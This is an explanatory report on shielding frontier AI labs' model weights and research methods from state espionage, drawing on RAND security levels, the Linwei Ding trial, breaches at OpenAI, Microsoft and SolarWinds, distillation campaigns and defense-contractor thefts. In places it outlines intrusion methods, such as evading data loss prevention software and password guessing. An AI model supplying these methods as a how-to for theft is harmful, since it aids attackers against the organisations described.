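# Protecting frontier AI labs from state espionage: the record of defense contractors, the security levels needed and their cost

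## What an AI lab has to protect, and how attackers and defenses are graded

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable AI models. A leading model costs a great deal to train and comparatively little to run, which makes it a tempting target for theft. Foreign intelligence services have long collected valuable technology for their governments, so labs have to take state-backed theft into account.

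Companies that build weapons for the US military have faced state-backed thieves for about two decades. Their losses, and the rules the government wrote in response, form a long public record of what happens when private firms try to keep a state out. Applying that record to AI labs first requires knowing what a lab holds, how a thief might reach it and how capable the thief is. Much of the vocabulary for describing these comes from RAND, a nonprofit US research organization that published a scale of attackers and defenses for AI labs in 2024 and extended it in 2026.

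### Model weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts or answers well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on protecting the weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research the lab put in. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra.

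A thief skips all of that and, according to RAND, needs only two things besides the file. One is computers to run the model, at an estimated 2024 cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which an engineer might work out from the file itself. The stolen copy then runs without the lab's monitoring or its restrictions on misuse, and the lab cannot recall it.

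The size of the weights file makes theft somewhat easier to detect. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. Copying out a single terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives the lab a chance to notice. Customers and most staff need only the model's answers, so a lab can also keep the weights on a small number of servers and let everyone else use the model through a narrow interface.

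### Algorithmic insights

Size does not protect algorithmic insights in the same way. These are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to cover them. Its best example is the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. Experts at the study's workshop said an idea that simple could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Most exist in several places at once (source code, slides, message threads, researchers' memories), and securing a lab's servers doesn't protect what its researchers know.

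A lab's methods are valuable partly because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is three halvings in two years, so a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs roughly eight times as much computing power as a leading developer to reach the same performance. Stealing the leading developer's methods could close much of that gap.

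An insight also stays useful for longer than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what a spy would have gained by stealing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers, before its inventors published it. The spy would not have obtained a working model, but the spy's employer could have used the method to improve every language model it trained from then on.

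That employer would have needed computers, data and engineers, though, so insights are worth less than weights to most thieves. The RAND team uses DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to show how much good methods can achieve with limited resources. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on about a tenth of the computing power. But the team notes in a footnote that the company's published figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and that outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A small group with stolen insights and no data center can do little with them except sell them to someone who has one.

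A lab that wants to protect its insights also has to protect its weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

### Discoveries that the models make

Labs now also have to protect the results their models produce, because a foreign government would want them. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices. It said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use.

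A discovery can do this because of how public-key encryption works. This kind of encryption lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line. It relies on calculations that are quick to do but, as far as anyone knows, hopelessly slow to reverse, such as multiplying two enormous prime numbers, where reversing means recovering the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, which is why AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) calls the mathematical assumptions shaky. A shortcut would be a piece of mathematics, so it would be easy to carry away.

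It remains unclear how bad the news is. The joint statement denies any "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day, the NSA issued a separate advisory telling the operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In the advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency wrote of a "significant threat" and warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. The two messages are reasonably consistent. Replacing encryption takes years, so a weakness that endangers little today can still be urgent.

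Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Alspach 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*). The companies said the post-quantum standards are unaffected. The NSA did not name the vulnerable systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), so outsiders can't judge how much computing an attack would take.

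A finding like this could be more valuable to a thief than either of the older targets, because it may be as compact as an insight and may not require an AI program to use. It becomes less useful against live communications as organizations upgrade, but a government that has stored encrypted traffic can still use it to read that archive. A thief could also steal the weights of the unreleased model that made the discovery and use them to look for more.

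### Four routes to the target

In 2024, RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal insights. Most of them follow one of four routes.

In a remote intrusion, which is what people usually mean by hacking, the attacker gets in over the network through a software flaw, a stolen password or a carelessly configured system. Some flaws are zero-days, meaning that no fix exists when attackers use them, but many intrusions don't require one. Remote intrusion is a current problem for anyone with sensitive data. On October 8, 2026, the NSA (2026) joined the FBI in publishing guidance against hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated tools with manual work to steal such data.

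An insider misuses legitimate access, whether out of a grudge, for money or for a foreign intelligence service. These services bribe and blackmail employees and try to get their own people hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked human intelligence (recruiting and questioning people) as the top threat to insights. Much of the experts' concern was about loyal employees who say too much at a conference or over dinner.

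Attackers can get around a lab's own defenses by tampering with the software, chips and services that every lab gets from suppliers. Open-source software is especially vulnerable because AI development depends on so much of it and almost anyone can contribute. The same experts rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible for attackers at every grade, down to amateurs. Tampering with hardware is much harder for attackers with few resources, since it takes physical access or connections in manufacturing.

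In distillation, a company buys ordinary access to a rival's model, sends it huge numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities without anyone breaking in to steal the weights, so a lab could guard its weights perfectly and still lose ground. On September 8, 2026, the NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused China-based AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones.

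A few of RAND's entries fall outside these four, including burglary, wiretaps and military takeover. Serious operations also combine routes. A spy might bribe an employee to plug in a doctored device, then carry out the rest of the attack over the network. RAND mentions one such device, a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full control of a computer.

### Grading the attacker and the defense

RAND grades each hacking operation separately instead of treating state-sponsored hackers as one category, because the same state runs both quick, cheap operations and enormous ones. Its five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, describe the people, time and money behind an attempt. RAND also sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the matching grade of attack it should stop.

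| Attacker grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateurs |
| OC2: professional, opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
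| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100, including spies and specialists in physical entry | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

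The money column understates the step from OC3 to OC4. The budget rises only tenfold, and $10 million for 100 people comes to $100,000 each for the year, which is hardly more than wages. But an OC4 attacker can also use everything a state has already built or can command, including hacking infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications, and the price of one operation doesn't include these. RAND similarly argues that estimates of what it "costs" to break into a system mean little for an attacker who developed the tools years ago and can reuse them.

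The wording in the last column also becomes less confident from SL1 to SL5. RAND says SL1 is "likely" to hold, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim it would.

According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the maximum of $10 million each, a hundred would cost $1 billion, the ceiling for a single OC5 operation. Older figures in RAND's report make that volume plausible. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the Pentagon budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. OC4 operations are therefore routine for a leading state, and a frontier lab only has to be among the hundred or so most interesting targets that year to attract one.

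Repeated attempts also make a breach more likely, even against a good defense. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's security defeats 95 percent of OC4 operations and that each attempt is independent. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. An SL3 lab would defeat a smaller share, because SL3 is designed to stop criminals and insiders. OpenAI and Anthropic are currently at SL3 or slightly below, according to a Financial Times report cited in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

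These grades rest on expert judgment rather than measurement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the 2024 report and found that they agreed much more about weak attackers than about OC4 and OC5, the two categories that cover state espionage. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the 2024 definitions with the same numbers, but renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and added a parallel set for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. A lab can aim for different levels on the two, for instance WSL4 and ISL2, if it thinks spies want its weights more than its methods. The headcounts are best read as equivalents, since RAND describes each attacker as "comparable to" so many individuals. A small team whose software does the work of fifty people therefore belongs in a higher category than its size suggests.

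### Defense contractors and the information they hold

A defense contractor is a private company that sells goods or services to a military. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter, is a defense contractor, and so is a machine shop that makes brackets for the plane. Both hold information that the government owns or wants to keep from rivals, and US rules sort most of it into two classes.

Information is classified when an authorized official judges that disclosing it would damage national security. The three grades are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. People need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it, and they handle it in approved facilities and on networks that the government keeps apart from the internet.

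Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to protect, even though it is not secret in that sense. Many weapon design documents are CUI. A contractor can keep CUI on the ordinary business network it uses for email and web browsing, provided the network meets the federal standard NIST SP 800-171.

A lab's weights are normally in neither class, since a company made them with its own money. In practice they are more like CUI, because they are valuable material that a private company keeps on systems it needs for business. The CUI standard is one item in the long list that makes up RAND's benchmark for SL3. A contractor that fully followed the standard would therefore have done only part of what RAND considers necessary against criminals and insiders, and the attackers who targeted the weapon designs were often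 states.

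## What is known about espionage against AI labs and technology companies

Public evidence of spying on AI labs varies widely in quality. Court verdicts are the strongest evidence because both sides can challenge the facts presented. Companies that disclose a break-in know their own systems well, but they choose which details to release. Governments usually withhold the intelligence behind their accusations, and security firms have a financial interest in reporting threats because they sell protection. Some claims, such as the suspicion that a foreign state already has copies of leading American models, are based only on inference.

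### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centers where it trains its AI models. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The judge later threw out the seven economic espionage convictions.

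Ding took plans for Google's AI supercomputers. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's own AI chips, details of its graphics-chip systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. This material was closer to what RAND calls algorithmic insight, since it would help a rival train its own models, and it included no model weights. In 2024, prosecutors said he had taken more than 500 files. A year later, the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised the number to more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors cited more than 2,000 pages.

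Linwei Ding needed no hacking skills to take Google's files. According to the original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied text from the files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Google had data loss prevention software, which monitors and logs transfers of company data. Prosecutors said copying the text through Notes helped him evade it, presumably because the new PDFs no longer looked like the original files.

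Google also checked where its employees were. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China, so the entry records wrongly showed him in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

Ding first uploaded files on May 21, 2022, and the main series of uploads ended on May 2, 2023. Google noticed nothing until he uploaded more files that December. An investigator questioned him, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files, or that he was running a startup in China. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

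Google reviewed his network history only around December 29, after learning that he had pitched the startup to investors in Beijing. The review came 19 months after the first upload. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

Google had records of the old uploads all along but no reason to check them, and investigators found the uploads once they looked. If Ding had stopped uploading files in May 2023 and not appeared on stage in Beijing, the company might never have found out.

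The harder question at trial was whom Ding took the files for. Prosecutors pointed to his application for a Shanghai government talent program, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing power. They also said he meant to help two entities that the Chinese government controls. His lawyer answered that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*).

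In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence against former Google engineer Ding supported the theft counts but did not show that he knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. By late 2023, months after the main uploads, Ding had, in the judge's words, merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

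On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term is far shorter than the ten-year maximum on each theft count, and than the 46 months another California engineer, Chenguang Gong, received for taking missile-detection technology from an employer (US Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). A sentence like Ding's may deter some employees, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service whose officers never appear in an American court.

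On October 19, the US government sanctioned Ding's company, the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three related funds and firms (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). The sanctions law covers anyone who engages in or benefits from major trade-secret theft, so the State Department did not have to prove a link to Beijing, a claim that had failed in court. Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

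### Insiders at chipmakers and rival labs

Prosecutors had a similar problem in an earlier case about memory chips. In the mid-2010s, engineers left the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American memory maker, for the Taiwanese chip company UMC. One of them took more than 900 confidential files. UMC was then developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese company. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it in 2024, finding that the government had not proved its case.

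In both cases it was fairly easy to establish the copying but not the state's involvement. Copying leaves logs, and a company that hires the thief leaves contracts and emails, but a competent intelligence service tries not to leave such evidence. An acquittal therefore doesn't rule out state involvement. The fact that the technology was headed for China doesn't prove it either, because many insiders steal for commercial reasons. In another chip case, with no public allegation that a foreign government was involved, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona admitted conspiring to steal design data and was sentenced to time served (The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*).

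AI labs have also accused one another of taking secrets. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that the company was poaching staff to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026, a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had not pointed to wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file an amended complaint. These allegations come from a commercial dispute and are weaker evidence than a verdict, but they show how exposed a lab is whenever a researcher changes jobs, since an employee who can take files to a competitor can also take them to a foreign government.

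### Intrusions at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, relies on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

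Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been stolen. They did not tell the FBI either. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well be right, but nobody has published the basis for that belief, and without a police investigation no outsider could check it. The public found out in July 2024, because two people talked to a reporter.

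Although the hacker got no weights, a forum like this is a good place to find a lab's research methods. Researchers there explain in plain language what works and what doesn't, which can be more useful to a competitor than thousands of lines of code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing harm from future AI, sent the board a memo after the breach saying the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him but said the memo was not the reason.

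The labs were also less worried about theft then. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that it would probably not be very harmful if someone else got hold of the company's latest technology, and a company with that view has little reason to publicize a break-in.

OpenAI was more open about an attempt in 2024, which it reported that October. SweetSpecter, a group OpenAI believed to be based in China, had emailed employees at their work and personal addresses. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached files that would have given them control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI said its filters blocked the emails to work addresses before delivery. This is about the clearest public example of a China-linked group targeting a leading AI lab's staff, and as far as anyone has disclosed, it failed.

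### Four break-ins at large technology companies

Technology companies have a longer record of losses to states than AI labs do, and their defenses were often better funded than a young lab's. Four cases stand out. Google announced the first, known as Operation Aurora, in January 2010. The second, in 2020, started at SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software. The other two were breaches of Microsoft that became public in 2023 and 2024.

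| Intrusion | Way in | Time undetected | What the attackers took | What an official review blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 to 2010 | A malicious web link and a zero-day in Internet Explorer | Probably several months | Google source code, reportedly including its login system | No public official review |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A hidden backdoor in a routine software update | About 15 months at SolarWinds, up to nine at its customers | Government and company emails, some Microsoft source code | The review board created in response never examined it |
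| Microsoft, 2023 | Forged logins, made with a stolen signing key | About a month | Emails of more than 500 people at 22 organizations | Avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2024 | A guessed password on an old test account | About seven weeks | Emails of executives and security staff, some source code | No comparable public review |

Aurora reportedly began with an instant message to a Google employee in China. The employee clicked a link to a page that took over the computer through a flaw Microsoft had not yet fixed. The attackers then reached developers' computers in California and, from those, the source code repository. Google said at the time that at least twenty other large companies had been targets. The security firm McAfee found that several victims had done almost nothing to protect their source code from someone already inside the network.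 Google later rebuilt its network so that a computer no longer gained access just by being inside it.

At SolarWinds, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the build system, which turns programmers' code into a finished product. They added a backdoor to the software, which SolarWinds unknowingly signed as genuine and sent to its customers. About 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers pursued further access at only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, which helped them stay hidden.

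The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, uncovered the operation after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. None of the other victims, including agencies with large security budgets, had raised the alarm.

In the 2023 intrusion, a group linked to China used a Microsoft signing key, a secret number with which a cloud service creates proof that a user has logged in. The key let the group forge that proof for any account. It dated from 2016 but still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that it also worked for government email.

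The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, because it had paid extra for detailed logs and set up its own alert for odd behavior. By then, the attackers had copied about 60,000 emails from that department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. It also reported that investigators had linked the same group to Aurora and to the 2011 theft from RSA, a supplier of login devices to defense contractors. Microsoft never established how the attackers got the key. It first suggested they had found it in a file from a crashed system, but later admitted it had found no such file. This should worry AI labs, because one of the world's best-resourced security teams could not trace the theft of one of its most sensitive secrets.

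Microsoft was next breached by Midnight Blizzard, its name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds attack. The group tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked, on a test account without a second login step. An old test application connected to that account still had broad access to the company's email. The group read emails of executives and security experts, apparently to learn what Microsoft knew about it, then used passwords and keys it found there to reach source code.

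Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) links an operator who uses AI to a group described in public reporting. The operator automated much of the work of targeting military, diplomatic and defense organizations, from developing tools to sending phishing emails. The report describes no activity aimed at AI labs, but a group that needs less human effort per target can go after more of them.

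Only one of these four intrusions led to a thorough official review, which found ordinary failings such as an outdated key and weak monitoring. The others involved similar failings, including unprotected source code at Aurora's victims and a forgotten test account at Microsoft. The attackers had skills and resources that few criminals can match, but neglected systems made the intrusions much easier. A company can fix those systems without knowing anything about the attacker.

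### Distillation

Governments have gone furthest in accusing Chinese companies of distillation. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the White House has accused China of it and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed in September 2026. According to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, the aim is to collect a model's outputs, work out how it reasons, and use both to train a different model.

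Anthropic had given a more detailed account in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending its Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies used resellers that spread the traffic across many accounts. The average was fewer than 700 requests per account, which a busy customer might easily send. Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment and usage data, and in some cases tips from other firms.

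Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's campaign, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot's and about 150,000 to DeepSeek's. The first stage of training a language model uses trillions of words, so 150,000 exchanges would add very little to it. But companies use far fewer examples in the later stages, where a model learns to reason or follow instructions. DeepSeek has reported using about 800,000 examples to pass on the abilities of its R1 model to smaller ones. By that measure, 150,000 exchanges would have been a useful but modest amount, and MiniMax's total would have been very large.

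The evidence for this is decent but one-sided. Anthropic's count of suspicious requests is probably sound, because it can see who used its service and how. But it can't see what the companies did with the answers, and nobody outside them can say how much of their models' ability came from Claude. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it benefits when their success appears to depend on American models.

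Calling distillation espionage stretches the word. The customer pays for the answers and breaks the seller's terms of use, possibly with false names, but doesn't enter any system without permission. (Whether distillation is good enough to make stealing the weights pointless is a separate question.)

### What security firms report

Security firms see attacks on their customers that neither victims nor governments make public. On October 1, 2026, one such firm, Proofpoint, described a group it calls TA419, which had impersonated well-known people in American AI circles. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes further campaigns in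 July, in which the hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and as a former State Department economist. They invited their targets to join a made-up policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages tried to collect passwords or install malware.

The emails went to fewer than ten people, who worked on AI policy at places such as think tanks and universities. Although Anthropic's name appears in the story, the campaign was not an attack on a lab. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. The campaign is not direct evidence of interest in the technology, though a government that cares this much about American export controls presumably cares about the technology too.

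Proofpoint tied the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Each of these clues can mislead, because different groups share tools and other governments would also like to read the email of people who shape American AI policy. The case is stronger because all three point to China. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

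Posing as an AI company is, by itself, weak evidence of espionage. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports that in April 2026 someone sent fake notices about Claude accounts to people at more than 2,000 organizations. The emails warned recipients that they had broken the rules and needed to act at once. That looks like ordinary mass fraud, which uses whatever brand people recognize. TA419's emails stand out because the senders wrote to only a handful of specialists, about the specialists' own field.

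Security firms such as CrowdStrike publish statistics, for instance on China's share of state intrusions into technology companies. Each firm counts the intrusions it sees on its customers' computers or during investigations that victims hire it for. It then tries to match each intrusion to a known group, and excludes those it can't match from the total.

If a security firm sees 100 intrusions and ties 40 of them to states, including 24 to China, it can truthfully report that China accounts for 60 percent of state intrusions, even though the origin of the other 60 cases is unknown. The best-hidden operations are the most likely to be among those 60 cases or missing from the data. American firms also see much less of what Western agencies do elsewhere, because they mostly protect customers in the United States and allied countries. Such percentages are good evidence that Chinese groups are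 very active against technology companies, but little evidence of how often AI labs in particular have had something stolen.

### No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights

As of early December 2026, no court, lab or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading closed model, meaning one whose developer does not release the weights.

Model weights have also leaked without a state or a break-in, when outsiders passed on copies that developers had given them. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. In 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model that the customer had received early.

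There may be no known theft of model weights because none has happened. Weights files are huge, so copying them out is harder and more conspicuous than copying a few documents. Chinese developers can hire researchers, read published papers and distill American models, all at much lower risk. This explanation fits the known cases reasonably well, since Ding took design documents and the OpenAI hacker took forum posts. Until recently, models also may not have been valuable enough for a state to use one of its best operations on them.

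The other explanation is that someone has stolen weights and the theft has gone undetected or undisclosed. Past breaches are some reason to take this seriously. Google missed uploads by Ding, an amateur at espionage, for 19 months. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public until the press found out. Microsoft learned of the forged logins from a customer. A stolen model could also stay hidden for years. A company that sold access to a copy of Claude or GPT would soon be discovered, but an intelligence agency could run one in its own data center without outsiders knowing. Governments that learn of such a theft may say nothing to protect their sources.

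The disagreement is mainly about how likely a theft would be to become public. To use an invented starting figure, suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. If they also think such a theft would have had a 40 percent chance of becoming public by now, the absence of any report should lower their estimate to about 20 percent, since 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20. If they put the chance of a theft becoming public at 90 percent, their estimate should fall to about 4 percent.

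The history of Google, SolarWinds and Microsoft suggests that 90 percent is too optimistic for an operation by a leading state. These companies or their customers eventually found the intruders, but intrusions that nobody found are missing from the record. No theft of weights has been confirmed, although some commentators treat it as an established fact, and the lack of a confirmed case doesn't prove that the labs' defenses work. The lack of reports is even weaker evidence that research methods are safe, because a thief can steal an idea without moving any data.

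## How states got into defense contractors

Defense contractors' losses to foreign states are better documented than those of AI labs. Several thefts ended in court, where prosecutors had to set out how the thieves worked, and in one case federal investigators published their technical findings. The record still has gaps because victims seldom discuss break-ins, and much of what the public knows about some cases comes from leaks or unnamed officials.

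### Data on the F-35 fighter

In April 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that spies had repeatedly broken into the F-35 program, the Pentagon's most expensive weapons project, and copied several terabytes of data on the plane's design and electronics. Six current and former officials confirmed the break-ins to the newspaper, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*.

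Spies broke into the Joint Strike Fighter program through weaknesses in the networks of two or three companies that were helping to build the plane. Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* cites the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said the spies had been inside since at least 2007. Lockheed Martin led the program, with Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems as its main partners, but the Journal did not say which companies' networks were breached.

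Discover Magazine's *Hackers Infiltrate Pentagon's $300 Billion Fighter Jet Project* reports that officials could not tell exactly what data the spies had stolen, because the spies encrypted it on its way out. Internet News' *Cyberspies Breach U.S. Fighter Data* (2009) reports that they did not reach the fighter jet program's most sensitive material, which was kept on computers with no internet connection. China's embassy called the accusations against its government fabrications.

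Documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden provided more evidence in 2015. A top secret NSA presentation described the theft of "many terabytes of data" about the F-35, including details of its radar, according to The Japan Times (2015). The Washington Free Beacon explained that the agency had an unusual view of the theft because it was breaking into foreign spies' networks and copying what they had stolen. The top secret marking applied to the presentation, and The Conversation cautioned that the stolen data may have been sensitive but not classified. Some news reports nonetheless concluded that China had top secret F-35 data.

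### QinetiQ North America

QinetiQ North America, the American arm of a British defense company, worked on drones, satellites and software for special forces. A former CIA director sat on its board from 2006 to 2008, so it had better access to advice about espionage than most firms.

In 2007, an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service told QinetiQ that someone had broken into two of its employees' laptops. The agent had come across the breach while working on another case and did not mention that the same hackers were attacking about 30 other contractors, according to The Register (2013). QinetiQ treated this and later signs of trouble as "isolated incidents", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese hackers drained secrets from top US military and spy contractor*.

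By 2009, the hackers had almost complete control of the computers in the division that made drones and robots. A specialist who investigated the break-ins later said, "There was virtually no place we looked where we didn't find them." During one 251-day stretch in 2009, the hackers were inside at least 151 machines, according to Nextgov (2013). POGO's *Company Hit By Chinese Hackers Still a Trusted Fed Supplier* estimates that they took about 20 gigabytes, or 1.3 million pages.

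The public knows this only because the activist group Anonymous hacked HBGary, a security firm that was helping QinetiQ, in 2011 and published its emails. Bloomberg reconstructed the story from them two years later. The emails are good evidence of what the investigators found, since nobody wrote them for publication, but weaker evidence of who hacked QinetiQ. Investigators blamed the Comment Crew, a group that security firms tie to the Chinese military, but The Register noted that nobody had explained how they reached that conclusion.

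The warning QinetiQ received in 2007 was accurate but helped little. The company dealt with the two laptops it had been told about and did not find out how far the hackers had got.

### Su Bin and the C-17 files

The case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with an office in Canada, shows how the thieves worked in more detail than any other, because the FBI obtained their emails. Su owned Lode-Tech, a company with a handful of employees that specialized in aircraft cable harnesses. *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* (Kidwell), a history by the US Air Force's investigative office, describes how Su used the business to make contacts across the defense industry. A former FBI counterintelligence chief says in *The Shadow War* (Sciutto, 2019) that Su would reassure a nervous contact that he wanted only one small system, not the whole F-35.

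From October 2008 to March 2014, Su worked with two Chinese military officers, telling them which people and companies to target. Their hackers then emailed employees at the California plant where Boeing assembled the C-17, a large military transport plane. The emails appeared to come from people the employees knew and contained a link that installed malicious software. The approach worked within a few months, in December 2009 or January 2010, according to The Washington Times (2019).

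Once inside, the hackers had far more files than they could use. According to the Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), they sent Su lists of file names, and on January 26, 2010, he returned a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted. Prosecutors argued that Su was essential because the hackers could break in but did not know what was worth taking. He also translated some of the stolen documents and helped write reports on them for the Chinese military's General Staff.

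The size of the theft is uncertain. In one report, the hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17, or 65 gigabytes, while prosecutors cited a claim of 85,000 files. The hackers had reason to exaggerate to the people they reported to. The documents in their emails are stronger evidence, and include a flight test plan for the F-35 that took almost 60,000 hours of skilled work to write. Prosecutors valued just seven of the C-17 manuals at nearly $1.9 million, while a defense expert valued them at about $742,000.

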